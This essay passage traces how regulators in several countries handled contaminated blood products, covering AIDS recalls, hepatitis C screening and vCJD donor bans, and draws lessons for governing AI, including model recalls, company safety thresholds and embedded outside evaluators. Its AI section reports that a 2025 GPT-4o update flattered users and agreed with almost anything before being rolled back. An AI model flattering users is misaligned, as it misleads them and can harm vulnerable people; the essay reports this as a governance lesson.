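New rules for donors do not make plasma already in storage any safer. On 24 March 1983 the FDA asked blood and plasma centres to screen out people at high risk of AIDS. Its letters did not explain what to do with existing plasma and concentrate from donors who had not been screened this way. The Institute of Medicine committee found no sign that the FDA had analysed how a recall would affect supplies, or had considered replacing the old stock in stages as new product arrived. The committee thought that whenever officials act to make new blood safer, they should also decide what to do about the old.

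Krever's report estimates in *The Risk in Factor Concentrates* (1997) that the new rules could not have affected the concentrate reaching patients until the autumn of 1983. Britain kept accepting the older product after deciding in July not to suspend imports. Manufacturers had little reason to destroy old stock that they could still sell.

Waiting for a donor to fall ill was a poor substitute for dealing with old stock. In *Factor VIII Batches HLA and HLB3046*, Snape (1985) told a haemophilia doctor that a donor to a British batch had developed symptoms of AIDS. The laboratory had prepared the plasma in November 1982 and sent the doctor 170 vials in June 1983. By the time Snape wrote in July 1985, a recall was pointless because the batch had expired in April.

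### The American recall debate

The FDA's blood advisers spent nearly all of their meeting on 19 July 1983 discussing recalls. The National Hemophilia Foundation wanted manufacturers to recall a batch automatically if one of its donors turned out to have AIDS, or symptoms that strongly suggested it. Michael Rodell, who spoke for the four manufacturers, said that in the worst case a frequent donor might contribute to 50 pools in a year, and recalling everything made from them would remove 25 million to 250 million units of factor VIII. The industry produced 800 million units a year, so three or four suspect donors could wipe out the national supply.

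This is true only at the top of the range. At 250 million units per donor, four donors would account for a billion units, but at 25 million it would take 32 donors to reach 800 million. According to the Institute of Medicine, the minutes contain no estimate of how often such a donor would turn up. Nor did the advisers seriously discuss putting each person's donations into fewer pools. Rodell's figures were also a reason for alarm about the product, as his own warning about four infected donors showed.

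The manufacturers' argument seems to have persuaded even the foundation's medical director, Louis Aledort, who presented its proposal and then pointed out that the foundation had drafted it before seeing the industry's figures. The advisers recommended deciding on recalls case by case, and the FDA agreed. It would consider how reliable the donor's diagnosis was, how long after the donation symptoms had appeared, and how a recall would affect supply. The committee called this "virtually a nonpolicy". The FDA set no threshold for any of these factors, and manufacturers had no dependable way of learning that a past donor had AIDS.

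The Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the FDA did not challenge the industry's claim because it apparently could not analyse the figures itself. The fear of shortage was reasonable, since some patients could bleed to death without treatment, but a regulator that can't check such a claim has to accept it or ignore it. In December 1994, when manufacturers were still using large pools, Rodell presented a similar scenario about CJD to the FDA's advisers.

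The number of people a recall would have saved is also uncertain. *The Risk in Factor Concentrates* cites a study of stored blood from American patients who used moderate or large amounts of factor VIII. More than 80% had HIV by the start of 1983 and more than 90% by that summer. A recall in July would have come too late for most of them. It could still have protected the others, nearly all of whom caught HIV by the beginning of 1985, as well as people who had used little or no concentrate. It might also have helped patients on factor IX, whose rate of new infections was highest in late 1983. Nobody at the meeting could have known these percentages, because there was no test.

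The case for removing unheated stock became much stronger as heated concentrate spread. The FDA licensed the first heated product in March 1983, and CancerNetwork's *Securing International Blood Supply Against HIV* suggests that recalling unheated product then may seem, in retrospect, the most prudent course. At the time nobody had shown that heating worked against AIDS, which made it legally awkward to ban only the unheated product. Some doctors also worried that heating would alter the protein and provoke antibodies that made treatment useless. In October 1984 the CDC reported that heating inactivated the virus, and manufacturers then switched quickly. At Miles, Cutter's parent company, heated product rose from 40% of factor VIII shipments in 1984 to 99% in 1985. But the FDA did not require a recall of the unheated product until 1989, after the companies had already withdrawn it.

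### France, Canada and Japan

In February 1985 Abbott applied to sell its HIV test in France, where Diagnostics Pasteur was preparing a French one. At a meeting of government advisers on 9 May, the prime minister's office asked the national health laboratory to hold Abbott's application a little longer. The French test received approval in June and Abbott's in late July, just before compulsory testing began on 1 August.

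Britain had no such instruction, and Langstaff found no deliberate plan to protect the British test, though he thought an instinctive preference for it had contributed to the delay. In a May 1985 memo, one official advised against being precise about the timetable for Abbott's test, partly because it was "preferable to have a British test" to choose from. Britain still began testing ten weeks after France, so a vague preference that nobody has to defend can delay a remedy for as long as an explicit order.

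The French delay over concentrate is harder to excuse. By May 1985 the managers of the national transfusion centre knew that their Paris pools were probably contaminated. At the end of that month they decided to keep distributing unheated concentrate until stocks ran out. The government kept reimbursing unheated products until 1 October, which gave the centre the summer to use them up. Courts later tried several of the officials and ministers involved.

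In November 1984 the Canadian regulator directed the Red Cross to replace unheated concentrate with heated. The Red Cross was still distributing unheated concentrate in the first half of 1985 and completed the change only in July, though it probably needed some of that time to obtain enough heated concentrate. Christos Tsoukas, a Montreal immunologist, followed 372 Canadians with bleeding disorders from 1984. Of the 193 who had HIV, 174 already had it when the study began. The other 19 caught it later, some of them perhaps from the unheated concentrate.

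Japan approved heated factor VIII only in July 1985, more than two years after the United States, and did not order a recall of the unheated product. The Japanese company Green Cross owned Alpha, one of the four American manufacturers, which had held a US licence for a heated product since early 1984. So a lack of know-how at Green Cross cannot explain the delay. The company continued to sell unheated factor IX into 1986, after its heated version was available, and some of its executives later stood trial.

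Heating could also fail, and by 1986 there were reports of HIV in patients who had used only heated concentrate. The British government recalled Armour's heated factor VIII that October. Canada recalled it in December 1987, two months after reports of infections there, and the Netherlands did so in February 1988. Here Britain was more than a year ahead of both countries, and its recall should have been reason enough for them to check their own supplies.

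### What the delays had in common

The French managers and Green Cross both had stock that they would lose money by destroying. If there had been no stock in the summer of 1985, nobody would have bought new unheated concentrate for uninfected patients. Whether anyone would buy the product now is a useful test for any old stock, because what it cost is no reason to give it to a patient.

Fear of a shortage was often a more respectable motive, but neither the British subcommittee nor the FDA estimated how large the shortage would be. Doctors in both countries could have reduced the risk of a shortage by giving the safest product to children and newly diagnosed patients first, then moving everyone else over as supplies grew.

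In Britain, the most damaging gap was the lack of a deadline. In March 1985 the Chief Medical Officer asked who would be accountable for completing the HIV evaluations, but two months later they had still not begun. John Patten, a junior minister, demanded a timetable on 30 May, and the results arrived two months later. No minister pushed for progress on hepatitis C screening. In August 1990 officials told Baroness Hooper, the minister responsible, that their advisers supported screening in principle, but did not mention that American blood banks had already started it. They did not ask her for a decision until December, and she gave it within four weeks.

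### Recalling an AI model

A company can withdraw an AI model from its own servers much faster than a blood service could withdraw its products. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users quickly complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that some of its testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before release, but that it went ahead because its measurements looked good and people in a trial liked the new version.

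OpenAI could act quickly because it had an earlier version ready, so users still had a model to use. Retiring GPT-4o itself was much harder. When OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers, who kept it until February 2026. By then several families had sued, alleging that the model's agreeable manner had contributed to suicides. The allegations were unproved, and OpenAI, like the haemophilia doctors, had reason to listen to people who valued the product. But the users who complained about losing the model were not necessarily the ones it might have harmed.

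Published weights are different because the developer doesn't hold the only copy. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, came out in October 2022. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a dataset used to train it contained more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safeguards. The company Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users had already uploaded duplicates.

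A recall of weights can therefore only slow their spread. Hosting sites can delete copies, cloud companies can refuse to run the model, and businesses that use it can replace it. Those steps would reach most ordinary users, much as a blood recall reaches most hospitals, but would do little to stop someone who had downloaded the weights to misuse them. Even if a company withdrew a hosted model because of what it could do, someone else might publish a comparable one within months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

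Developers who intend to publish weights can keep the model on their own servers for a while first, as Moonshot briefly did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This works like storing plasma before use, because the developer can still withdraw everything if a fault appears before the weights are published. A few weeks would have been enough to catch GPT-4o's flattery, which users noticed within three days, but not the problem with Stable Diffusion's training data, which took 14 months to come to light.

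## Settling in advance who decides and what triggers action

Britain's hepatitis C screening slipped for 18 months partly because nobody had to decide by a particular date. With AIDS, it was often unclear who was responsible for the safety of blood, and officials in Washington and London had to work that out while they were still learning how dangerous the blood had become.

### Nobody in charge in Washington

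Three American agencies shared responsibility for blood. The CDC tracked diseases, the FDA regulated blood banks and manufacturers, and the National Institutes of Health supported research. All three reported to the Assistant Secretary for Health, who therefore had the authority to make them work together. But the Institute of Medicine committee found little evidence that the Assistant Secretary or the agency heads took part in decisions about blood in 1983 and 1984. Officials several levels below them made most of the decisions. All four posts changed hands between 1982 and 1984, which probably made it harder for anyone to take charge.

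The FDA relied heavily on its Blood Products Advisory Committee, the panel that discussed recalls in July 1983 and surrogate tests that December. The panel included prominent representatives of blood banks and manufacturers but no consumer representatives. The FDA had no procedure for evaluating the panel's advice and, as in the recall debate, could not check the figures supplied by the industry it regulated, so it had little choice but to do what the panel recommended.

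Industry members knew more than anyone else about supply, and the Institute of Medicine committee did not want to exclude them. It recommended a balance between members with and without ties to industry, at least one voting consumer representative, and no votes on policy for anyone with a real or apparent conflict of interest. Under these rules, a blood banker could probably sit on the panel and speak, but not vote. The committee also suggested appointing fewer specialists and more people who were good at weighing evidence.

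A consumer's vote might have changed little in July 1983, since the manufacturers' figures seem to have swayed even the National Hemophilia Foundation's medical director. The foundation also had financial ties to the plasma industry, which eventually seriously damaged its credibility. An FDA analyst who could question Rodell's estimates would have helped more than another vote.

### Many committees in London

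Much of the advice British officials received came from one person, Arthur Bloom. Diana Walford told the Infected Blood Inquiry that the DHSS deferred to the haemophilia centre directors on the risks and benefits of treatment, and Bloom chaired their organisation. He also sat on a central committee for transfusion research. When its working group on AIDS wanted a link with the Medical Research Council's AIDS working party, it decided to invite him. He also advised the Haemophilia Society. Officials who consulted several of these bodies could easily hear the same mistake from each.

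Galbraith's paper could fail to reach ministers without anyone deliberately hiding it. He sent it to the DHSS on 9 May 1983, the day the government called a general election. Lord Trefgarne, who recalled running the department day to day during the campaign, had instructions not to make substantive new policy decisions. Civil servants chose which papers to send to a minister's office, and the office then chose which of those the minister needed to see. Lord Glenarthur took over responsibility for blood in June, and officials did not always brief new ministers on earlier developments. The election may partly excuse officials for not telling ministers about the paper in May, but the DHSS had almost five weeks between polling day and the July meeting to show it to Glenarthur.

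The committees overlapped but missed the main question. Ian Hann, a doctor who had worked in Scotland, told an earlier inquiry that "having a dozen committees doesn't solve the problem". An Advisory Group on Hepatitis began work in October 1980, weeks after Walford had warned colleagues that non-A non-B hepatitis could be fatal, but did not discuss the disease until 1989. In August 1983 Walford proposed consulting the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens about AIDS. She thought it "by no means the best possible source of advice", but it already existed. Its working group concentrated on people who handled infected material, and its chair later said that the members lacked the knowledge to study blood products in detail. The Medical Research Council's working party dealt with research. The transfusion working group met in October 1983 and January 1984, and may never have met again.

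The UK set up an Expert Advisory Group on AIDS in January 1985, but it had no overarching committee on viruses in blood until April 1989, ten months after officials proposed one. Langstaff thought that an earlier committee might have prevented some of the delays. That is plausible for 1983, when Galbraith would have had an obvious place to send his paper. A single committee could end the duplication, but the new one had no deadlines and was slow to advise on hepatitis C screening.

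### Signs that oblige someone to act

The Institute of Medicine committee wanted one senior official, a Blood Safety Director, to lead the federal response to any threat to the blood supply. The director would not represent any single agency. A Blood Safety Council of officials, academics, industry representatives and patients would report to the director. The council could make the FDA, the blood banks and the manufacturers explain their decisions in public, but it would have no regulatory power.

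The committee also wanted the Public Health Service to write down, before the next threat arrived, what it would do once concern passed a certain level. The committee called these rules presumptive triggers. They would apply unless someone could give a good reason against them, whereas in 1983 the people who wanted to act had to make the case for it.

| Sign | Required action |
|---|---|
| Someone proposes a way to make blood products safer | Government takes responsibility for analysing and developing it |
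| An analysis of costs and benefits begins | Analysts count secondary benefits, such as protection against other infections |
| Epidemiologists identify a group of donors at high risk | Members of the group stay away, and collectors keep plasma from it separate |
| A plasma company tightens its donor screening | Every other company considers why it should not do the same, and work starts on a common standard |
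| A partly effective measure with minimal risks becomes available | Blood services use it unless it is certain to be redundant before it does any good |
| A new test or treatment comes into use | Manufacturers recall untested or untreated products as quickly as possible |
| A recall begins | Regulators give clear guidance and monitor it |
| An agency receives new information relevant to its actions | It tells the people affected what is known, what is not, and what their options are |

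The committee wanted each response to be proportional to the size of the risk and the quality of the evidence. Some triggers would only oblige officials to consider the options or collect more information. Because a new germ can spread quickly through the blood supply, even a low level of suspicion should make senior officials consider how to manage it. Under these rules, the three haemophilia cases of July 1982 would have called for a high-level meeting, but not a ban. If withdrawing a product immediately would harm patients, manufacturers could recall it in stages.

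The committee set a similar rule for warnings. An agency that wanted to disregard a CDC alert should have to support its position with evidence as strong as the CDC's. Critics could then not dismiss a new warning just because the CDC had been wrong before, as it had been about swine flu, and would have to answer the evidence for each one.

These triggers contain no numbers. Someone still has to decide what counts as a high-risk group, a minimal risk or the quickest possible recall, and a reluctant official could argue that a trigger had not been met. The FDA's recall letters of July 1983 did not make clear whether companies had to obey them. The committee asked the FDA to state in future whether it was giving an order or advice.

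### What one trigger would have changed in 1983

In December 1982, Alpha Therapeutics decided to turn away high-risk donors. Under the Institute of Medicine committee's rules, that decision would have required the rest of the blood industry to respond, whatever it believed about the cause of AIDS.

Alpha's competitors soon followed anyway, so the rule would have mattered mainly for the volunteer blood banks, which refused in January to ask men whether they had sex with men. Under the rule, they could have kept refusing only if they adopted another measure they believed would protect patients at least as well. A confidential form like New York's might have qualified. The committee thought that concerns about stigma and supply should influence how blood banks screened donors, but not whether they did.

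The FDA would then have had to monitor the results. Some centres eventually asked donors direct questions, and the committee concluded that if the FDA had followed those experiments carefully, it would soon have found the blood bankers' fears groundless. It could then have required direct questions everywhere.

The FDA actually wrote to blood and plasma centres on 24 March 1983, about three months after Alpha had acted. The trigger could have saved much of that time, and probably more in getting donors asked direct questions. Nobody can say how many infections this would have prevented, but cases were doubling every six months, so three months was a long delay.

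The rule would also have changed the incentives for going first. Cutter's executives had hoped to get ahead of their competitors on surrogate testing. A company with that motive might not bother if competitors had to match every safety measure at once. But a company that feared losing donors or raising its costs would no longer face those risks alone.

The committee gave two versions of this trigger. In its summary, the other companies would only have to consider why they should not follow, but in its fuller explanation, the FDA would require them to take equally effective action. The milder version is better when the evidence is poor, since the first company may have acted to impress customers or avoid lawsuits.

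### How blood services decide now

After the disasters of the 1980s and 1990s, many blood services tried to eliminate risk at any cost. Canadian Blood Services' *Improving blood safety through a risk-informed approach to complex decision-making* (2023) calls this approach unsustainable. Experts at a 2010 conference in Toronto agreed that blood could never be completely free of risk. In 2015 the Alliance of Blood Operators, an international group of blood services, published the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework. All four UK blood services now use it. Ryan's *Making decisions the right way* (2016) lists standardising how blood services in different countries make decisions among the framework's aims.

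Under the framework's eight principles, blood services should do more good than harm, be fair, be transparent, consult people, use both evidence and judgement, keep measures practical and proportionate, stay vigilant and keep improving. Staff work through six stages: preparation, defining the problem, planning who should take part, assessment, evaluation and decision. They list the options for dealing with a risk, assess both the risk and the options, and judge whether the risk is intolerable, tolerable or acceptable. They then score the options and recommend one. If there is too little evidence to do this, they can fall back on the precautionary principle.

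As the terms are usually used, an acceptable risk needs no further action. A tolerable risk is worth taking for its benefits, as long as someone keeps reducing it where practical. An intolerable risk must be reduced, or the activity must stop. Which category a risk falls into depends on how serious the disease is, what it would cost to reduce the risk, and who bears the risk and who benefits.

In 1983 the British subcommittee made one judgement about concentrate for everybody, although the same vial could have fallen into different risk classes depending on the patient. The risk of AIDS would have been intolerable for someone with mild haemophilia who could have had DDAVP before a minor operation, but tolerable for someone bleeding into the brain in a hospital with no other product.

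According to Canadian Blood Services, blood services have used the framework to assess hepatitis E, the tick-borne parasite *Babesia microti*, and threats to the immunoglobulin supply. The UK's advisory committee on blood safety used it to assess rules about who may donate. The framework gives staff an orderly way to reach a decision, but a committee could still take two years to complete its six stages. Preventing such delays would require triggers for starting an assessment and a deadline for finishing it.

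Langstaff also left five principles. He took them from his chapter on surrogate testing for hepatitis C, used them to close the lessons in his main report, and repeated them in the letter that ended the Infected Blood Inquiry on 31 March 2026:

- Patient safety should be the paramount, guiding principle.
- A search for certainty can be an enemy of progress.
- Authorities should address risks quickly and consistently, and look objectively at the evidence they have without making unjustified assumptions.
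- A clear structure for making decisions helps.
- Cost is relevant, but patient safety should be the starting point.

Langstaff calls safety "paramount" but accepts that cost matters. Elsewhere, the Infected Blood Inquiry praises the blood services' framework, which its designers built to move away from the idea of safety at any cost. The principles make most sense if officials first ask what would protect patients, then whether the cost or side effects make it unreasonable. Kenneth Clarke started with cost when he at first balked at the price of HIV testing.

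### The thresholds AI companies set for themselves

AI companies' safety frameworks work much like the Institute of Medicine committee's triggers. A company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and if it finds one, it has to add certain safeguards. State and EU rules now call for the largest developers to have such frameworks but let the companies set most of the thresholds.

Anthropic set out its rules in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (February 2026), OpenAI in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google DeepMind in the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). The companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

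| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | Include help with chemical or biological weapons, and automating AI research | Help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Include help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, and automating AI research |
| Main safeguards | Protection against misuse and against theft of the weights | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development too at "Critical" | Tighter security for the weights, and a written safety case before release |
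| Who decides | Chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy | Senior leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board | Google's own management |

With these rules, people can at least find out who decides, which was hard in Washington in 1983. The rules also let companies act without proof of harm, as Anthropic did when it applied its ASL-3 protections. But under all three frameworks, nobody outside the company can overrule its decisions. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold are also responsible for the company's revenue. The blood banks had a similar conflict of interest, because they were estimating a risk that would cost them money to reduce.

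OpenAI's "Critical" level shows how much can depend on the company's own judgement. Its 2025 rules called for halting further development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. By December 2026 it had released two models that it rated Critical for hacking, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The releases may have followed the rules, if OpenAI specified the safeguards first, but OpenAI itself judged whether those safeguards were adequate. It did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra for falling short of its standards, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) it said stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

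### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

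Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. Governments had been slow to regulate AI. A single company probably could not put some of the strongest safeguards in place, such as protecting model weights from the best-resourced governments. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

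Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning a promise as it became harder to keep. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, November 2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November (*AISN #86*, Center for AI Safety, November 2026).

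The signers included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want faster AI development, so they did not all agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The charge about pausing also applies to Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to disclose any adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic attracted more criticism partly because it had promised more.

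The episode supports the general objection that a company can rewrite voluntary triggers when they start to constrain it. Outsiders can place little reliance on a rule that the company can change. The company is also most likely to change it at the worst time, when a model is close to the threshold and the company has already paid to train it.

Anthropic could reply that rules written in 2023 had to change as it learned more. The history of blood safety partly supports this. In 1995 the FDA still required manufacturers of immunoglobulin to pool plasma from many donors so that the product would contain a wide range of antibodies, but pooling also made contamination more likely. The Institute of Medicine committee wanted the Blood Safety Council to reconsider the rule. It also wanted the FDA to periodically review important decisions made under uncertainty and to assign someone to watch for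 changes. The British subcommittee's decision of July 1983 shows why a general intention to look again is not enough.

But new knowledge justifies only some of what Anthropic did. Unclear test results are a good reason to redefine a threshold. Competition and slow governments may be good reasons not to pause alone, but they do not make a model less dangerous. The committee's rule for CDC warnings suggests a fair test. To relax a safeguard, a company would need evidence about the danger at least as good as the evidence that led it to adopt the safeguard. The company could also apply the relaxed rule only to models it had not yet trained.

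Neither measure would solve the problem of competitors, and Anthropic has a point about this, since OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength. For blood, the Institute of Medicine committee recommended that the FDA make every company match the first one's precaution or adopt something as effective. No regulator does that for pauses in AI development. Until one does, any leading developer can argue, usually at least partly correctly, that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

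### Evaluators inside the companies

A threshold is useful only if someone finds out when a model has crossed it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared the staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

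In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other research groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask a group to delay publication.

This is a clear improvement on the FDA's advisory panel, because METR's staff can look at a company's records themselves. They also have no product to sell, unlike the blood banks and manufacturers.

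The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, though, because they work for a regulator that can see confidential records and order a bank to change its practices. METR can publish its findings and hope someone acts on them. If a company redacts a passage, there may be no public official who has read it. The companies also choose which evaluators to admit, which gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with them even if nobody applies pressure.

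METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare them and may notice if one is hiding something that the other discloses. But METR's blind spots could also affect what the public learns about two of the three leading developers. Officials in 1983 had the same problem when they kept consulting bodies that Bloom advised. OpenAI also uses three other groups, which reduces the danger if they examine some of the same questions as METR.

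Delays may matter more than redactions. At the rate METR measured in November, the time horizons of the newest models would grow by almost 80% during a three-month delay, so a report could come out after the company had replaced the model it described. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute could receive the full reports immediately and keep the companies' legitimate secrets confidential, which would give someone outside the companies a chance to object before a release.

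## Weighing what a precaution costs, and lifting it in time

The Institute of Medicine committee wrote its triggers mainly to make officials start precautions. It said much less about ending them, beyond asking the FDA to review important decisions from time to time. Few blood services had planned how their early precautions against vCJD would end, and some of those precautions lasted more than twenty years.

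### Britain acts on a theoretical risk

On 9 April 1996, three days after *The Lancet* published the first description of vCJD, 16 leading figures in British blood transfusion met in Edinburgh. They had hardly any evidence on whether blood could transmit the disease. According to the Infected Blood Inquiry, they agreed to take precautions anyway, and from August the transfusion services asked every donor about a family history of CJD.

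In October 1997 the Chief Medical Officer announced that three people with vCJD had been blood donors. Six of their plasma donations had gone into pools for making blood products, and by the end of the month the National Blood Authority had recalled albumin and factor VIII from 26 sites. In November Frank Dobson, the health secretary, asked the researcher John Collinge to explain the risk to him in person. Misfolded proteins called prions cause CJD, and Collinge thought white blood cells probably carried much of the infection. Dobson decided on leucodepletion, which removes white cells from donated blood. He went straight to the prime minister, Tony Blair, who agreed at once, whereas Galbraith's paper on AIDS had never reached even a junior minister.

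In 1983 the Committee on Safety of Medicines endorsed the decision to keep importing American concentrate. In April 1998 it advised against making blood products from British plasma, because nobody could rule out a theoretical risk. The government set aside £30 million to buy foreign plasma, and manufacturers used no British plasma after the end of 1999. In July 1998 the government also announced a £70 million filtering programme, which covered the whole UK by October 1999.

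Most of the replacement plasma came from the United States, where large companies were buying up the smaller plasma collectors. To protect its supply, the Department of Health bought the largest remaining independent collector, Life Resources Incorporated, in December 2002. In 1998 the department had also begun paying for children and new patients in England to receive recombinant factor VIII, which is made by genetically engineered cells. It did not become available to all British patients with haemophilia A until 2004–05.

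All these measures came before December 2003, when the government reported the first probable transmission. The patient had received blood in March 1996 from a donor who died of vCJD about three years later. Within three months of the report, ministers barred anyone who had received a transfusion since 1980 from giving blood. Angela Robinson, the National Blood Authority's medical director, remembered the period as one of "enormous things at great cost which we had not done before".

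### Donor bans abroad

British blood services could not turn away everyone who had eaten British beef, but blood services in other countries could. The US and Canada both announced similar bans on 17 August 1999, and the FDA (1999) gave American blood centres six months to comply. Canada's blood services had first surveyed their donors to find out how many had travelled to affected countries.

In January 2002 the US tightened its ban because vCJD cases were rising in Britain, BSE was spreading in Europe, and researchers appeared to have passed BSE from one sheep to another by transfusion (FDA, *Revised Preventive Measures to Reduce the Possible Risk of Transmission of Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease*, 2002). The FDA assumed that a day in continental Europe carried at most 5% of the risk of a day in Britain, so it treated five years on the continent as equivalent to three months in Britain.

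| Ban | Whom it excluded | Estimated effect | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, August 1999 | People who had spent 6 months or more in the UK, 1980–96 | Removed 87% of donors' exposure to BSE in the UK | Replaced in 2002 |
| US, from May and October 2002 | 3 months in the UK, 1980–96; 5 years in France or elsewhere in Europe since 1980; 6 months on US bases in Europe; a transfusion in the UK since 1980 | Removed 90% of total exposure, weighted by risk; lost about 5% of donors | 2020 for most of Europe and the bases; 2022 for the UK, France and Ireland |
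| Australia, December 2000 | More than 6 months in the UK, 1980–96 | Lost 5.3% of donations | July 2022 |
| Canada, August 1999, extended later | Long stays in the UK, and later in France and the rest of Western Europe | Turned away about 1% of first-time donors | Late 2023 |

The later American restrictions removed less risk than the first one. In a question-and-answer document, the FDA estimated that the first phase of the 2002 rules would remove 59% of the risk remaining at the time, and the second phase another 13%. If the 1999 ban and the 2002 rules together removed 90% of the original risk, the 1999 ban alone removed about 64%. The second phase of the 2002 rules, which excluded people who had lived elsewhere in Europe, would then have removed less than 5% of the original risk. The FDA expected large coastal cities, where more people travel, to lose up to 10% of their donors under the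 new rules.

The FDA made one sensible exception. People who had lived in Europe outside Britain and France could keep donating plasma for manufacturing, because processing seemed to remove agents like the one that causes vCJD and because some plasma products were scarce.

### What the precautions achieved

The best evidence on transmission of vCJD through blood comes from tracing British patients' donations. The FDA's *Recommendations to Reduce the Possible Risk of Transmission of Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease* (2020) reports that 18 of the 178 patients had given blood that researchers could trace to 67 recipients. Four recipients probably caught the infection from it. Three died of vCJD after receiving unfiltered red cells between 1996 and 1999, and the fourth died without symptoms but had abnormal prions in the spleen.

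The UK inquiry counts five infections because it includes a man with haemophilia who probably caught the infection from factor VIII. Doctors found the prion in his spleen after he died of something else. The 67 had all received transfusions, so he was not among them. (The inquiry's vCJD chapter describes four of the five as having had symptoms, but the FDA and Roberts and colleagues count three.)

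Langstaff found a "dramatic, informative contrast" with the response to HIV and hepatitis. He thought the precautions, probably leucodepletion most of all, may well have saved significant numbers of people from infection, though he acknowledged that nobody can know what would have happened without them. He also warned that successful public health measures lose support because the dangers they prevent come to look imaginary.

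Transfusions given before 1999 offer a rough idea of how many infections the filters prevented. People who had caught vCJD from beef must have been giving blood for years, yet doctors know of only three patients who fell ill from those transfusions. Cases caused by beef peaked in 2000, so the number of donors close to falling ill would soon have dropped anyway. Without filters, the extra deaths over the next decade would probably have been closer to ten than a thousand. Many more people could have been infected but died of something else before it made them ill.

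The record for plasma products is also reassuring. By January 2005, nine donors who later developed vCJD had given 23 donations that went into 187 batches. Doctors told about 4,000 people with bleeding disorders that they were at increased risk, but only one of them, the man with the infected spleen, is known to have had the infection.

Filtering may also deserve less credit than it gets for the small number of vCJD cases. In *All Clinically-Relevant Blood Components Transmit Prion Disease following a Single Blood Transfusion*, researchers gave sheep blood from animals infected with BSE, and filtering out the white cells did not prevent transmission. *Heterogeneous transfusion risk linked to variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* (Rontard, Mikol and colleagues, 2026) reports on 27 macaques, one of which developed vCJD after receiving filtered red cells. Researchers had deliberately infected the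 donor animals, so the results do not show how often filtered human blood would transmit the disease. In the macaque study, the blood that transmitted vCJD came from animals with heavy infection in the spleen and lymph nodes. If the same is true of people, few carriers can infect anyone, which would explain the small number of cases better than filtering does.

### Whether the bans abroad were over-cautious

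Outside Britain, the bans protected patients from a much smaller danger. Only four people in the US have ever had vCJD, and all had lived abroad and none had given blood in the US. More than 4.4 million American service members, veterans and civilians may have eaten British beef on bases in Europe, and the US ban excluded those who had spent six months or more there.

Claire Gannon wanted to give blood because a transfusion had saved her when she nearly died in childbirth in Britain. She told CTV News (*Blood transfusion recipient eager to return favour*) that Britain turned her down because of the transfusion. After she moved to Canada in 2013, she was ineligible for another ten years because she had lived in Britain.

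Jay Brooks (2011), in *Using Basic Ethical Principles to Evaluate Safety Efforts in Transfusion Medicine*, complained that regulators tended to focus on reducing one risk and ignore the effect on the overall safety and availability of blood. His criticism could apply to the bans abroad even if Langstaff is right about Britain. Britain had 178 of the world's 232 vCJD cases, and its main measures, filtering and imported plasma, cost money but kept its donors. Countries with far less exposure were giving up donors to avoid a much smaller risk.

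When the bans began, though, nobody knew how small the risk was. The upper end of the forecast made in 2000 was 136,000 deaths, which would have meant that about one British resident in 440 was infected. Someone who had spent six months in Britain between 1980 and 1996 had about one thirty-fourth of a resident's exposure over that period, so their risk would have been one in 15,000. The worst case in the 2003 forecast was 540 deaths, which would put the same visitor's risk at about one in 4 million.

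Regulators could have relaxed the bans at that point, but within a year the first transmission by transfusion came to light, and a survey of stored tissue suggested that one person in 4,000 in Britain might be a silent carrier. The American ban of 1999 was therefore reasonable, and so was keeping it for some years after 2003. The extension to people who had lived in continental Europe was harder to justify even in 2002, because it removed so little risk.

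### Infections averted and donations lost

A donor ban saves lives if the chance that a barred donation would have killed a patient is greater than the chance that someone dies for lack of it. If *p* is the proportion of barred donations that carry the infection, *t* the chance that an infected donation transmits it, and *h* the number of deaths caused by each missing donation, the ban does more good than harm when *p* × *t* is greater than *h*. (This counts every infection as a death, which favours the ban.)

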